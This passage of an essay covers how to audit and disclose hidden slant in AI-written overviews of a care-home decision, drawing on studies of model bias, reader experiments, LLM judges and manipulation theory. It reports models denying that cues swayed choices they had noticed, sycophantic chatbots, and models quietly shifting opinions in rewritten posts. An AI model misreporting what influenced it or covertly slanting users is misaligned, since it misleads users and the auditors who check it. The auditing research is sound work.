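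Some cues backfired. Of the significant effects, 17.7 per cent in the life-saving choices and 10.5 per cent in the stereotype questions went against the cue, though almost none did in the everyday dilemmas. When the researchers asked the models about a sample of these backfires, the models identified the cue in 78 per cent of them and denied that it had affected the choice. An auditor therefore can't rely on a model's own account of what swayed it. All these results concern forced choices, and nobody has yet run the same audit on overviews.

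Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, came closer, because they let models answer freely. Their simulated user had belonged to one religion for life, felt drawn towards another, and asked for the model's thoughts. The 14 religions, counting atheism and agnosticism, gave 182 possible conversions, with each direction counted separately. Twenty models each answered all 182, for a total of 3,640 answers. GPT-5.4 rated each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it).

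Israelsen and colleagues define a model's asymmetry as the average of |*J* − *L*| over all 14 religions, where *J* is the model's average rating for joining a religion and *L* is its average rating for leaving it. A model that averages 5 for both joining and leaving is encouraging but symmetric, while one that averages 5 for joining and 3 for leaving favours the religion. Anthropic's models tended to discourage conversions and the others tended to encourage them. The researchers take no position on which a chatbot should do, and think either policy is defensible if the model applies it to all religions alike.

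Every model showed some asymmetry, but that alone proves little. The measure ignores the sign of each difference, so random variation would push it above zero even for a fair model. The agreement between models is better evidence. All 20 favoured joining Catholicism over leaving it, and leaving the Jehovah's Witnesses over joining them. Buddhism looked symmetric on average only because some models strongly favoured it and others strongly disfavoured it.

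Individual answers show how a model can lean while covering both sides. When a Protestant felt drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, GPT-5.4 credited the group with strong community and moral discipline, and listed drawbacks such as shunning and pressure to conform. It then advised the user to explore "very cautiously", and the answer scored 2. Without that advice, it would have been close to a moral overview.

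The researchers point out that an asymmetry is not necessarily a bias. For example, some religions do not accept new members, and some are much harder to leave than others. The same applies to the care-home question, because moving into residential care is harder to undo than waiting.

The ratings have weaknesses too. GPT-5.4 rated the answers but was also one of the models tested. Six human raters checked its ratings on 28 answers and agreed closely, but the evaluation prompt described the task as detecting bias, and the human raters had the same purpose in mind. The researchers also give opposite accounts of whether GPT-5.4 or the humans found Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers more encouraging. Brown (2026), in *Is AI really neutral about religion?*, notes that the study had not been formally peer reviewed by September 2026. The study did not measure whether the answers affected anyone.

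### Asking readers which way a text leans

The working test of influence requires both overviews to pass as neutral, so the auditor has to ask readers whether each one seems neutral. The readers should not know who wrote the text or that other versions exist. They should also come from both sides, because people who favour the move may notice different faults from people who oppose it.

Suppose readers rate the overview from −3 (leans towards staying) to 3 (leans towards moving). Supporters of the move give it −1 on average, and opponents give it 1. Each group sees the text as tilted against it, and the midpoint is 0, which a fair text might produce. If supporters give it −0.2 and opponents 1.6, the midpoint is 0.7, and the text probably leans towards moving. The auditor should weight the two groups equally, or the result will depend on how many of each signed up.

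*Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) suggests that such ratings miss some kinds of slant. In two preregistered experiments, language models edited partisan news to remove bias, and readers with opposing politics judged the results. Changing individual words was not enough to shift those readers' views. The researchers conclude that perceived bias depends mainly on the ideological frame of the argument. If so, readers may pass an overview with a loaded verb, even if the verb affects them. The models also overestimated how well their changes worked, so the auditor shouldn't use a model to predict the ratings.

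Blinded readers are also unlikely to notice that the overview leaves out the night carer, for the same reasons the daughter would not. A good rating means only that the text seems neutral to them, which it must for any influence to stay hidden.

### An experiment with readers

The auditor can then apply the rest of the working test, assigning new readers at random to one of four groups instead of two.

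| Group | What its difference from the default group measures |
|---|---|
| Default overview | |
| No overview | The total effect of reading the overview, including what readers learned from it |
| Same considerations in reversed order | The effect of order |
| Different selection of the same length | The effect of selection |

The group that reads no overview is not necessarily closer to the right answer. If readers of the default overview favour the move more than people who read nothing, that may be because they learned about the danger at night. Comparing the default order with the reversed order is easier to interpret, because both groups read the same considerations, so new information cannot explain a difference. Each group should read several overviews from the earlier sample, since any single text might be unusual.

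*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) describes a useful design for handling readers' prior views. The researchers recruited Republicans and Democrats and assigned each to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot without mentioning bias. After the tasks, they explained the deception and let people withdraw. An auditor could recruit people who lean towards and against residential care. The auditor could also ask how much they know about the subject and how far they trust AI, because in the search experiment by Xu and colleagues, summaries of benefits had more effect on the attitudes of people who knew less about the topic and of those who trusted AI more.

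The number of readers depends on the smallest effect the auditor wants to detect. With *n* readers in each of two groups, the standard error of the effect size *d* is about √(2/*n*). A result is significant at the 5 per cent level when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80 per cent chance of getting such a result, the true effect has to be about 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.80 in all. Setting *d* equal to 2.80 × √(2/*n*) gives

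*n* = 15.7/*d*².

Detecting an effect of *d* = 0.25, about the size that Xu and colleagues found for one-sided summaries, requires about 250 readers per group. Detecting an effect of 0.14, which Shu and colleagues found for ordinary AI summaries of history, requires about 800, and an effect of 0.10 requires about 1,570. Halving the effect quadruples the number of readers needed. An auditor who plans all three comparisons in the table needs about a third more readers per group to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent.

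By this rule, the study by Shu and colleagues was small for the effect it reported. If its participants were split evenly, each of its four groups had 478 people, and a true effect of 0.14 would reach significance only about 58 per cent of the time. Significant results from studies this small tend to overstate the effect, so the true figure could well be lower.

An auditor who asks readers for their opinion both before and after they read the overview needs fewer readers, about half as many if the two answers have a correlation of 0.7. But people who have just stated an opinion may change it less than they otherwise would, and the daughter doesn't state one before she reads.

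### When a result shows neutrality

An auditor who runs this experiment with 100 readers per group and finds no significant difference can't conclude that the overview is neutral. If the true effect were 0.14, an experiment of this size would miss it about five times in six, and a smaller one would miss it even more often.

To show neutrality, the auditor has to use an equivalence test, which assumes a meaningful effect unless the data rule one out. She first sets a margin of effects small enough to ignore, such as −0.10 to 0.10. She then calculates a 90 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, and calls the texts equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin.

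Suppose the two groups differ by 0.02. With 250 readers per group, the interval runs from −0.13 to 0.17, so the result is neither a significant difference nor evidence of neutrality. With 1,713 per group, it runs from −0.04 to 0.08, which is inside the margin of 0.1. That group size also gives an 80 per cent chance of passing the equivalence test when the true difference is zero. The number of readers needed per group is about 17.1 divided by the square of the margin, so a margin of 0.05 would require nearly 7,000.

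A large study can find a statistically significant difference that is inside the margin. With 5,000 readers per group, for example, an effect of 0.05 would be statistically significant but too small to matter by the auditor's own standard. She has to choose the margin before seeing the data. Someone who thinks that even small effects matter when they reach millions of people will want a narrower one.

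The same logic applies to counts of texts. Blandfort and colleagues at first treated a model as neutral if its choices did not differ detectably from an even split, which mistakes a failure to find a difference for evidence that there is none. They then repeated the analysis with stricter definitions, including one that required the whole 95 per cent interval to lie between 45 and 55 per cent, and found similar rates of asymmetry. By that definition, an auditor needs nearly 400 overviews to show that a model opens with each side equally often, even if the sample splits exactly in half. A sample of 100 can reveal a strong habit but is too small to rule out a weak one.

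### What a small effect means across many readers

Even an effect as small as *d* = 0.14 can change some readers' decisions. Suppose that readers' opinions follow a normal distribution and that the threshold between "he should stay" and "he should move" lies in the middle. Shifting everyone by 0.14 standard deviations would then move 5.6 readers in 100 across the threshold. An effect of *d* = 0.25 would move 9.9, and *d* = 0.10 would move 4.0.

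The effect is smaller when readers are less evenly divided. If 84 per cent already favour keeping a parent at home, a shift of 0.14 towards moving changes the decision of 3.6 in 100 readers, and if 98 per cent do, it changes about 1. Most readers won't change their decision in any case. The overview matters most to those who were nearly undecided, as many people who ask for one are.

Human advisers influence people too, but they do not all push the same way. Suppose 10,000 advisers each push the people they advise by 0.14, and each is equally likely to push either way. The average push across the population would typically be about 0.14/√10,000, or 0.0014. If one chatbot replaced them all and pushed everyone by 0.14 towards moving, the pushes would not cancel out. Among 100,000 families with evenly divided opinions, about 5,600 more would decide to move.

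Human advisers are not really independent. Doctors share their training, and neighbours often share a religion, so their influences cancel out less than this calculation suggests. There is also more than one chatbot, but most users rely on a few companies, whose models may have the same leanings.

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues found signs of such shared leanings. They instructed nine models from five families to improve people's social media posts on contested topics while preserving their meaning. The models still shifted the opinions in the posts, and models from different families mostly shifted them in similar directions, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. The opinions the models gave when asked directly predicted these shifts only moderately (correlation 0.41). They expressed a favourable view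 of atheism, for instance, but made other people's posts less favourable to it. An auditor who only asks a chatbot what it thinks about care homes could therefore be misled about how its overviews lean.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also modelled what happens when people influence one another through such a system. Opinions run from 0 to 1. Each person holds on to their original opinion with weight λ and gives the rest of the weight to what others appear to think. The AI changes each opinion *x* before others see it to

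*mx* + (1 − *m*)ν,

where ν is the opinion that the AI treats as neutral and 1 − *m* is the strength of its pull. The researchers compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" with a fixed opinion whom everybody listens to. In the simple case where everyone starts with the same opinion *x*<sub>0</sub>, opinions finally shift by

(1 − λ)(1 − *m*)(ν − *x*<sub>0</sub>)/(1 − (1 − λ)*m*).

Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, ν is 0.8 and *m* is 0.9, so the AI changes an opinion of 0.5 by 0.03. If people give their original opinion a weight of 0.3, the group ends up shifting by 0.057, almost twice as much. With a weight of 0.1, the group shifts by 0.142, nearly five times 0.03. With a weight of 0.6, it shifts by only 0.019, so the network dampens the AI's effect when people hold firmly to their views.

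The model describes software that rewrites messages between people, whereas an overview usually reaches one person. The model becomes relevant if the daughter forwards the overview to her brother, or if families discuss what chatbots have told them. A small effect could also grow through repeated use. In AlphaGalileo's press release *AI's hidden bias*, Daniel Karell, the history experiment's senior author, calls the effects "modest" but says they could compound in people who consult chatbots often. The experiment measured a single session, so it can't show whether they do.

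### How an audit can go wrong

Reading thousands of overviews is slow, so auditors often have a language model classify their content. If this judge overlooks the same considerations as the model being tested, the audit will miss those omissions. For example, an overview that leaves out religious duty may get full marks for coverage if the judge overlooks it too. Judges may also favour output from related models. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites research that found this preference, and warns against treating a judge's agreement as independent verification.

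More judges do not necessarily help. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how far judges make the same mistakes. Among judges built on the same Qwen3 model, the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97, and among MiniMax judges it was 0.66 to 0.71. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that *k* correlated ones are worth:

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation. Five judges with a correlation of 0.95 are worth 1.04 independent ones, and five with a correlation of 0.7 are worth 1.3. Mixing model families under the same prompt did not make the errors independent either. Even a strong judge, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7 per cent of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers it was comparing. That is an awkward fault in a tool for detecting order effects, so an auditor should always run comparisons both ways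 round.

The best safeguard is to have people code some of the overviews. The sample should include texts with deliberate faults, such as an overview where the auditor has removed the father's wish, to see whether the judge notices. A small sample isn't very reassuring, because a judge that makes no mistakes on 28 texts could still be wrong about one text in ten.

A reference list from a single group creates a similar problem, even if people do all the coding. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* suggests letting the list vary between groups as one remedy. The auditor could then report that an overview covers nine of the ten considerations on the social worker's list but only five of the ten on the priest's. Reporting both figures is more useful than averaging them, because an average of 0.7 would hide the disagreement.

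Finally, an overview can pass every check based on counting and still shift readers' views. The two short overviews built from the daughter's table both have a balance of 0 and the same coverage, but they would lean in opposite directions even if each gave the two sides equal word counts and alternated between them. Only a comparison with the group that reads a different selection could reveal this.

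A model that opens with the same side 68 times in 100 fails a count of which side comes first, but if readers judge only at the end, as some research on mock jurors suggests, the order may hardly affect them.

Counts also become less informative once developers train models to do well on them. A model trained to give each side the same number of words can still give one side weaker reasons. An auditor should therefore keep some measures private and run the reader experiment on overviews that scored well, not just on suspicious ones.

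## Telling readers about the influence and giving them control

Suppose the writer of the care-home overview has balanced the selection, alternated the reasons and revised the wording, but an auditor's experiment finds that the overview still shifts readers towards the move by 0.14 standard deviations. Nobody at the company wanted the shift. The developer must decide whether the remaining slant wrongs the daughter, and whether to warn her, let her edit the overview or give her an open verdict instead.

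### Whether a slant that nobody chose is manipulation

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as imposing a hidden influence on another person's decision-making. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's judgment, and coercion leaves her only one acceptable option, but in both cases she knows what is happening. In their example, a woman loves martinis but should not drink. If her friends openly put martinis in front of her, they tempt her without manipulating her. If they post articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing that she will see them and hiding their purpose, they manipulate her, even if she makes a better decision as a result.

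The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that hiddenness is hard to define, because nobody knows every cause of their own choices. Susser and colleagues reply that people don't need to know every cause if they can rely on sound assumptions. A smoker who sees a graphic health warning can guess that officials put it there to discourage smoking. If the alcohol lobby had secretly paid for the warning to turn smokers into drinkers, that assumption would be false and the influence would be hidden. The daughter probably assumes that an overview without a verdict doesn't favor any side, and the auditor's result shows that she is wrong.

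But Susser and colleagues would not call the slant manipulation, because they require that someone intend the influence to be hidden. People expect to miss some influences on their choices, but they do not expect others to interfere deliberately. By that standard, the developer has not manipulated anyone when the auditor first reports the slant. That defense is weaker a year later if the developer has read the report, left the overview unchanged and told nobody, because it is then choosing to leave the daughter's assumption uncorrected.

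Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation need not be hidden. He borrows the case of a father who tells his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York. She cancels the trip out of guilt, though she can see what he is doing. Klenk also points out that if manipulation had to be hidden, whether a salesman was manipulating a buyer would depend on whether the buyer saw through him. Policymakers who believe manipulation must be hidden may find it easier to educate the public than to restrain the manipulators.

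Klenk defines manipulation as aiming to make someone do, think or feel something while disregarding whether the method reveals to them any reasons they have for it. He used to call this disregard carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he writes that the word suggested lazy people rather than schemers, and he now calls it indifference.

This definition also exempts the slant, because nobody aims for the father to move. It might still apply to the company, though. If the developer trains the model to end with whatever kind words bring users back, without caring whether those words give them a reason to return, the developer manipulates them into returning. A lean towards residential care would be a by-product. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a Cardiff University blog post, discusses only influence that is not accidental. It is debatable whether that excludes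 the slant, since a model that opens with the same side in 68 of 100 overviews does so regularly, even though nobody intended it.

Thaler and Sunstein defend choice architecture partly by arguing that some of it is unavoidable, since a cafeteria director, for example, has to put the food in some order. Their definition of a nudge, which Susser and colleagues quote, covers any feature of a choice's setting that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives. A feature can meet this definition even if nobody chose it, so the model's habit of opening with the burning pan could count as a nudge.

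Every overview has an order, so a developer can't be blamed just for using one, but that doesn't excuse a particular order when a better one is available. If an overview shifts readers by 0.14 and the developer could replace it with one that shifts them by 0.05, the need for some order doesn't justify the larger shift. A chatbot also has more freedom than a cafeteria, because it can vary the arrangement for each reader and ask her what she wants to know.

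Levy goes further in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019) and rejects the assumption, shared by critics and defenders of nudging, that nudges bypass reasoning. He argues that a well-designed nudge presents reasons to mental mechanisms whose function is to respond to that kind of reason, so refusing to nudge can deprive people of good reasons. In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, he also argues that the mechanisms people use to weigh testimony by its source are very plausibly part of rationality.

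If a geriatrician put the trial stay at the top of a leaflet, the daughter could reasonably infer that the geriatrician recommends it. But if a model puts the burning pan first by default, she can infer nothing about her father from its position. The pan is still a reason to move him, so Levy's argument justifies mentioning it, but not the extra weight it gains from coming first.

Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, agrees that people can reason well while being nudged, since many mental shortcuts are good rules, but worries that designers can use this good reasoning to lead people to the designers' own ends. Nobody designed the slant in the care-home overview, but a developer that sold advertising to care homes would have a motive to leave it uncorrected.

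The unintended slant is not clearly manipulation on these accounts, but it is still objectionable because the daughter relies on the overview being balanced when it isn't. It is more objectionable once the developer knows about the slant and could easily reduce it. Disclosing the slant would correct her false assumption, but the slant may still influence her.

### Warning labels on a flattering chatbot

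The simplest disclosure is a label, and some legislative proposals would require one on chatbots. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested three labels in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Each of their 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict from their own life, such as having excluded someone, with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's conduct as reasonable and justified.

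One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners above the whole conversation. The first identified the chatbot as AI, the second warned that it might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third gave the same warning and added that such behaviour harms relationships and well-being. The table gives each label's effect size *d* compared with no label.

| Outcome | AI label | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
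|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | Below 0.08 in size | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity of the chatbot | Below 0.08 in size | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they had been in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 0.03 | 0.06 | −0.01 |

The AI label had no detectable effect on any outcome measured, much as naming ChatGPT as the adviser had made almost no difference in the trolley experiments. The two warnings made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. But none of the labels had a statistically significant effect on how right people thought they had been or on their willingness to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings may offer "a false sense of protection".

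The contrast between perception and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The stronger warning changed perceived objectivity by 0.11, which was significant, and belief in being right by 0.09, which was not. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a label as ineffective only if its 95 per cent confidence interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 or more. Only one of the four comparisons between the flattery warnings and no label on the last two outcomes meets that rule. For belief in being right, the intervals include reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20, which is more than the whole slant in the care-home overview. The experiment had no group with an impartial chatbot, so it can't show what share of the flattery's influence a warning removed.

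Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, and the warnings did not change that feeling. An overview probably relies less on it. The researchers also suggest that a general warning may not seem personally relevant, because people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. The same could easily happen with an overview. The daughter may see an accurate banner saying that the order of reasons can influence readers, and assume it applies to other people.

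A label also leaves the person being influenced to correct for the influence, which worries Klenk. The daughter would have to guess which way the overview leans and by how much, after a day at work and an evening with her father. One alternative Ibrahim and colleagues propose is changing the model so that it includes several perspectives. One of their suggested remedies for a flattering chatbot therefore resembles a moral overview.

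### Telling people about a default

Experiments on defaults are more relevant to order and selection, because a default influences people without flattering them. Critics had predicted that disclosure would weaken such nudges. The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that they "typically work best in the dark".

*Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) tested this with an imaginary advance directive, a document that records which treatments a person wants if she becomes too ill to say. The participants were Carnegie Mellon University alumni and New York Times readers, with an average age of about 50. Each filled in a form on which the researchers had already ticked either the options that prolong life or those that favour comfort. Some learned beforehand, and the rest afterwards, that the researchers had set defaults and that other people had received the opposite ones. Everyone then filled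 in a second form with nothing ticked.

The table shows how many chose comfort, averaged over five treatments such as dialysis and a feeding tube.

| Form and disclosure | Comfort already ticked | Prolonging life already ticked | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, not yet told | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 |
| First form, told beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 |
| Blank second form, told beforehand | 53.8% | 45.4% | 8.4 |
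| Blank second form, told after the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 |

Advance notice was associated with a gap about two-fifths smaller, but more than half of it remained. Loewenstein and colleagues present this as good news for policymakers, who can be open about a helpful default without losing its effect. But the writer of an overview wants to remove the influence, so the remaining gap is a problem for her.

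On Levy's account, a person might treat a default as a recommendation, which would give her a reason to accept it. Participants who knew that others had received the opposite default had no such reason, yet the default still influenced them. This account could explain the part of the effect that disclosure removed, but it does not easily explain the rest.

The comparison with an overview is limited because the directives were imaginary, the participants were unusually well educated, and a default gives people a ready-made answer, whereas an overview only influences how they reach one. The defaults also had no effect on the participants' overall goal. More than three-quarters chose comfort whatever the researchers had ticked, perhaps because they already had firm views. A daughter with a firm view might likewise need no disclosure, and an overview might still influence one who is nearly undecided,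 even after she reads the disclosure.

Later work suggests that disclosure can provoke resistance. In experiments reported in a conference poster (Chew, 2023), people who learned that a default had gone against their preference reported more psychological reactance, the urge to resist a threat to one's freedom. People who reported more reactance were also more interested in learning how to record their own wishes in an advance care plan. That response could be useful, since it leads people to state what they want. But a daughter who reads that an overview leans towards the move might overcorrect and dismiss a good reason for moving.

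### When reasons make a model seem impartial

A disclosure also has to compete with the impression the text itself makes. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) had 165 people in Russia, in four groups of about 41, answer 18 moral dilemmas. A control group answered alone. In another group, each participant joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same scripted answers. The other two groups heard a robotic voice that they took for an AI system. One group heard only its answers, and the other also heard one or two sentences of reasons, such as an appeal to harm minimisation. On 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answers went against common moral norms.

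People conformed more to the AI that gave reasons than to the AI that gave none (*d* = 0.80), and about as much as others did to the six actors. But people who heard the actors privately wrote down a different answer from the one they had spoken 56 per cent of the time, compared with 2.6 per cent for the AI that gave reasons. The researchers infer that the people who conformed to this AI had really changed their minds.

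The interviews suggest why. Participants described the AI that gave no reasons as a "soulless machine" or thought it needed more training. Those who heard reasons thought it rational and well informed about ethics. One of them said it had these principles built into it and agreed that it had given "something of a hint", but still felt the decision was entirely their own. Susser and colleagues worry about influence that leaves people feeling this way.

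The groups were small, and the researchers used the interviews only as illustration. The measure of conformity is also hard to interpret. It records how far a person's answers were from "predicted" responses, which the researchers derived from the control group, but closeness to people who heard no scripted answers should show independence. The result conflicts with the trolley and laptop experiments, in which reasons added nothing to the effect of a recommendation. Perhaps people need a reason before they will accept an answer that seems wrong to them. The AI always took a side, so the experiment shows that short, principled reasons can make a verdict seem impartial. An overview, which has no verdict, may well seem even more impartial, but Venerina and colleagues did not test one.

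### A stated rule, a note of omissions and a second overview

The experiments on labels and defaults did not test the remaining remedies, so the case for them rests mainly on argument and indirect evidence.

A stated selection rule helps the daughter only if she can use it to work out what is missing. "This overview covers the main considerations" is as little help as the fault tree's branch for all other problems, which hardly made students think of the missing faults. If she reads that every consideration comes from a checklist for carers, she can see that the people who compiled the checklist knew nothing about her promise.

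The stated rule also has to be the one that shaped the text. When Blandfort and colleagues asked models about cues that had swayed them, the models usually denied the influence. A model that explains its selection afterwards may therefore give a rule it never followed. The developer can avoid this by having the model write a full list, then using a program to cut it by the stated rule.

A note listing what the writer left out can make an overview more one-sided if the note is incomplete. With the invented weights from the earlier table, the first of the two short overviews leaned towards moving by 9. If a note names everything that overview left out and the daughter gives those considerations half their weight, the lean falls to 4.5. If the note names only the time for her son and the company for her father, which together add 7 in favour of moving, and she again gives them half their weight,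 the lean rises to 12.5.

A note listing omitted considerations cannot include any that the model never thought of. But Zhu and Lazar found that models covered far more considerations in a checklist than in an analysis, so a model could probably write much of the note from its own checklist. Naming the omissions also gives them some prominence, and a note at the end may influence readers more because they read it last. The writer should give each omission one short phrase and mix the two sides.

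The chatbot could also offer a second overview in a different order. If the daughter's judgment changes with the order, she learns that she is nearly undecided, which is useful to know. But she cannot read the second overview as if she had never seen the first. In the experiment on advance directives, the defaults on the first form still left a gap of 11 points after full disclosure and a blank form.

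A second overview with a different selection could help more. The two short overviews leaned in opposite directions, but together they contain all ten considerations. A daughter who reads both and counts each consideration once finds the same number on each side. This works because the overviews in the example omit different considerations. If she asks the same chatbot again, the new overview may leave out the same ones, so the developer would have to instruct the model to include the considerations it left out the first time.

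### Letting the reader add and remove considerations

The daughter can also correct the overview. De Marco and Douglas, in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, distinguish whether a nudge is transparent from whether people can easily resist it, two questions that debates about nudging often conflate. She could cross out an argument without knowing why it came first. Conversely, the participants who filled in advance directives knew about the defaults and still followed them.

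Letting her add considerations is the best way to include facts that only she knows. If she adds her father's wish and her promise to the first overview, the totals become 24 for moving and 31 against. Letting her remove considerations is riskier. If she removes the religious duty because she doesn't want to think about it, the lean towards moving grows from 9 to 14. An editable overview can thus become the kind that mirrors the reader, which Fisher and colleagues warn may expose her to fewer opposing views. One compromise is to let her remove any consideration and show the removed ones in a list below.

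She won't add a night carer if she has never heard of one, so even with this control, the overview needs a note of what it left out. The model may also rewrite the rest of the overview to suit her, since Tennant and colleagues found that models write more to justify a user's view once the user has stated it. When she adds the promise, the other sentences should therefore stay the same. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest a related remedy for flattery, in which the model asks questions that help users reason through their situation.

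### An open verdict or a silent slant

Some people will think that all this effort disguises an opinion, and that the chatbot might as well state it. Susser and colleagues give the best reason for stating it. A person who knows that somebody is trying to influence her can weigh that fact as she deliberates and defend herself against the influence. The daughter could show a recommendation to her brother, who would certainly contest it, but neither of them can contest a lean they haven't noticed.

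The case against an open verdict is that it probably moves people more than an overview does. In the laptop experiment by Landes and colleagues, advice shifted judgments by about 0.25 standard deviations, whether or not it came with sensible reasons. The care-home overview shifts them by 0.14 standard deviations. Among evenly divided readers, the verdict would change about ten decisions in 100 and the overview about six. These figures come from different tasks, so the comparison is rough. If some readers rejected the verdict completely and the rest still shifted by 0.25 on average, about 44 per cent would have to reject it for its overall effect to fall to 0.14.

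Telling readers about an influence gives them a chance to resist it, but the evidence that they would is weak. Participants in the laptop experiments followed the advice of a chatbot they had come to think incompetent, and most subjects in the trolley experiment believed that they would have reached the same judgment without the advice. Klenk's example of a guilt-tripping father also shows that an open influence can still be wrong if it gives the person no reason.

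But a larger influence is not always worse. If the daughter asks what the chatbot thinks, understands its reasons and agrees, nobody has wronged her, even if thousands of other people do the same. A verdict on a contested question is a problem because it would spread one company's opinion to all of them. A hidden slant reaches just as many people but affects them less, and outsiders can detect it only by running experiments with hundreds or thousands of readers.

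If the developer knows about a large slant and cannot reduce it, stating a verdict openly is more honest. When the slant is small, as it is here, it is better to keep the overview and publish the size of the slant. The developer could write, "In tests, about six more readers in 100 favoured the move after reading this overview." Anyone can check that statement, and it doesn't recommend anything. It may not cancel the slant, but it lets the brother, a journalist or a regulator hold the company to account.

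The chatbot can still give a view if the daughter asks for one. It should state the main reason for its view and the fact that would overturn it, so that she has something specific to dispute. For example, it could say, "A trial stay seems best, mainly because nobody is with him at night. If you could afford a night carer, that reason would largely disappear."

### A disclosure for the care-home overview

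The experiments give little reason to expect much from a general warning, so the disclosure should consist of facts that the daughter can use. It should also be short, because she is tired and has already read the overview. Assuming that a program cut the list and chose the order, the disclosure could read:

> This overview compares staying at home with the current help, adding a night carer, trying the care home for a month and moving there permanently. It includes reasons that could change what you, your father or your family would choose. It leaves out the effects on his carer and his neighbour. It does not cover promises you may have made him or duties your religion may teach, because you have not mentioned any. A program chose at random which side came first. In tests, about six more readers in 100 favoured the move after reading an overview like this one. You can add or remove any reason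 without changing the others.
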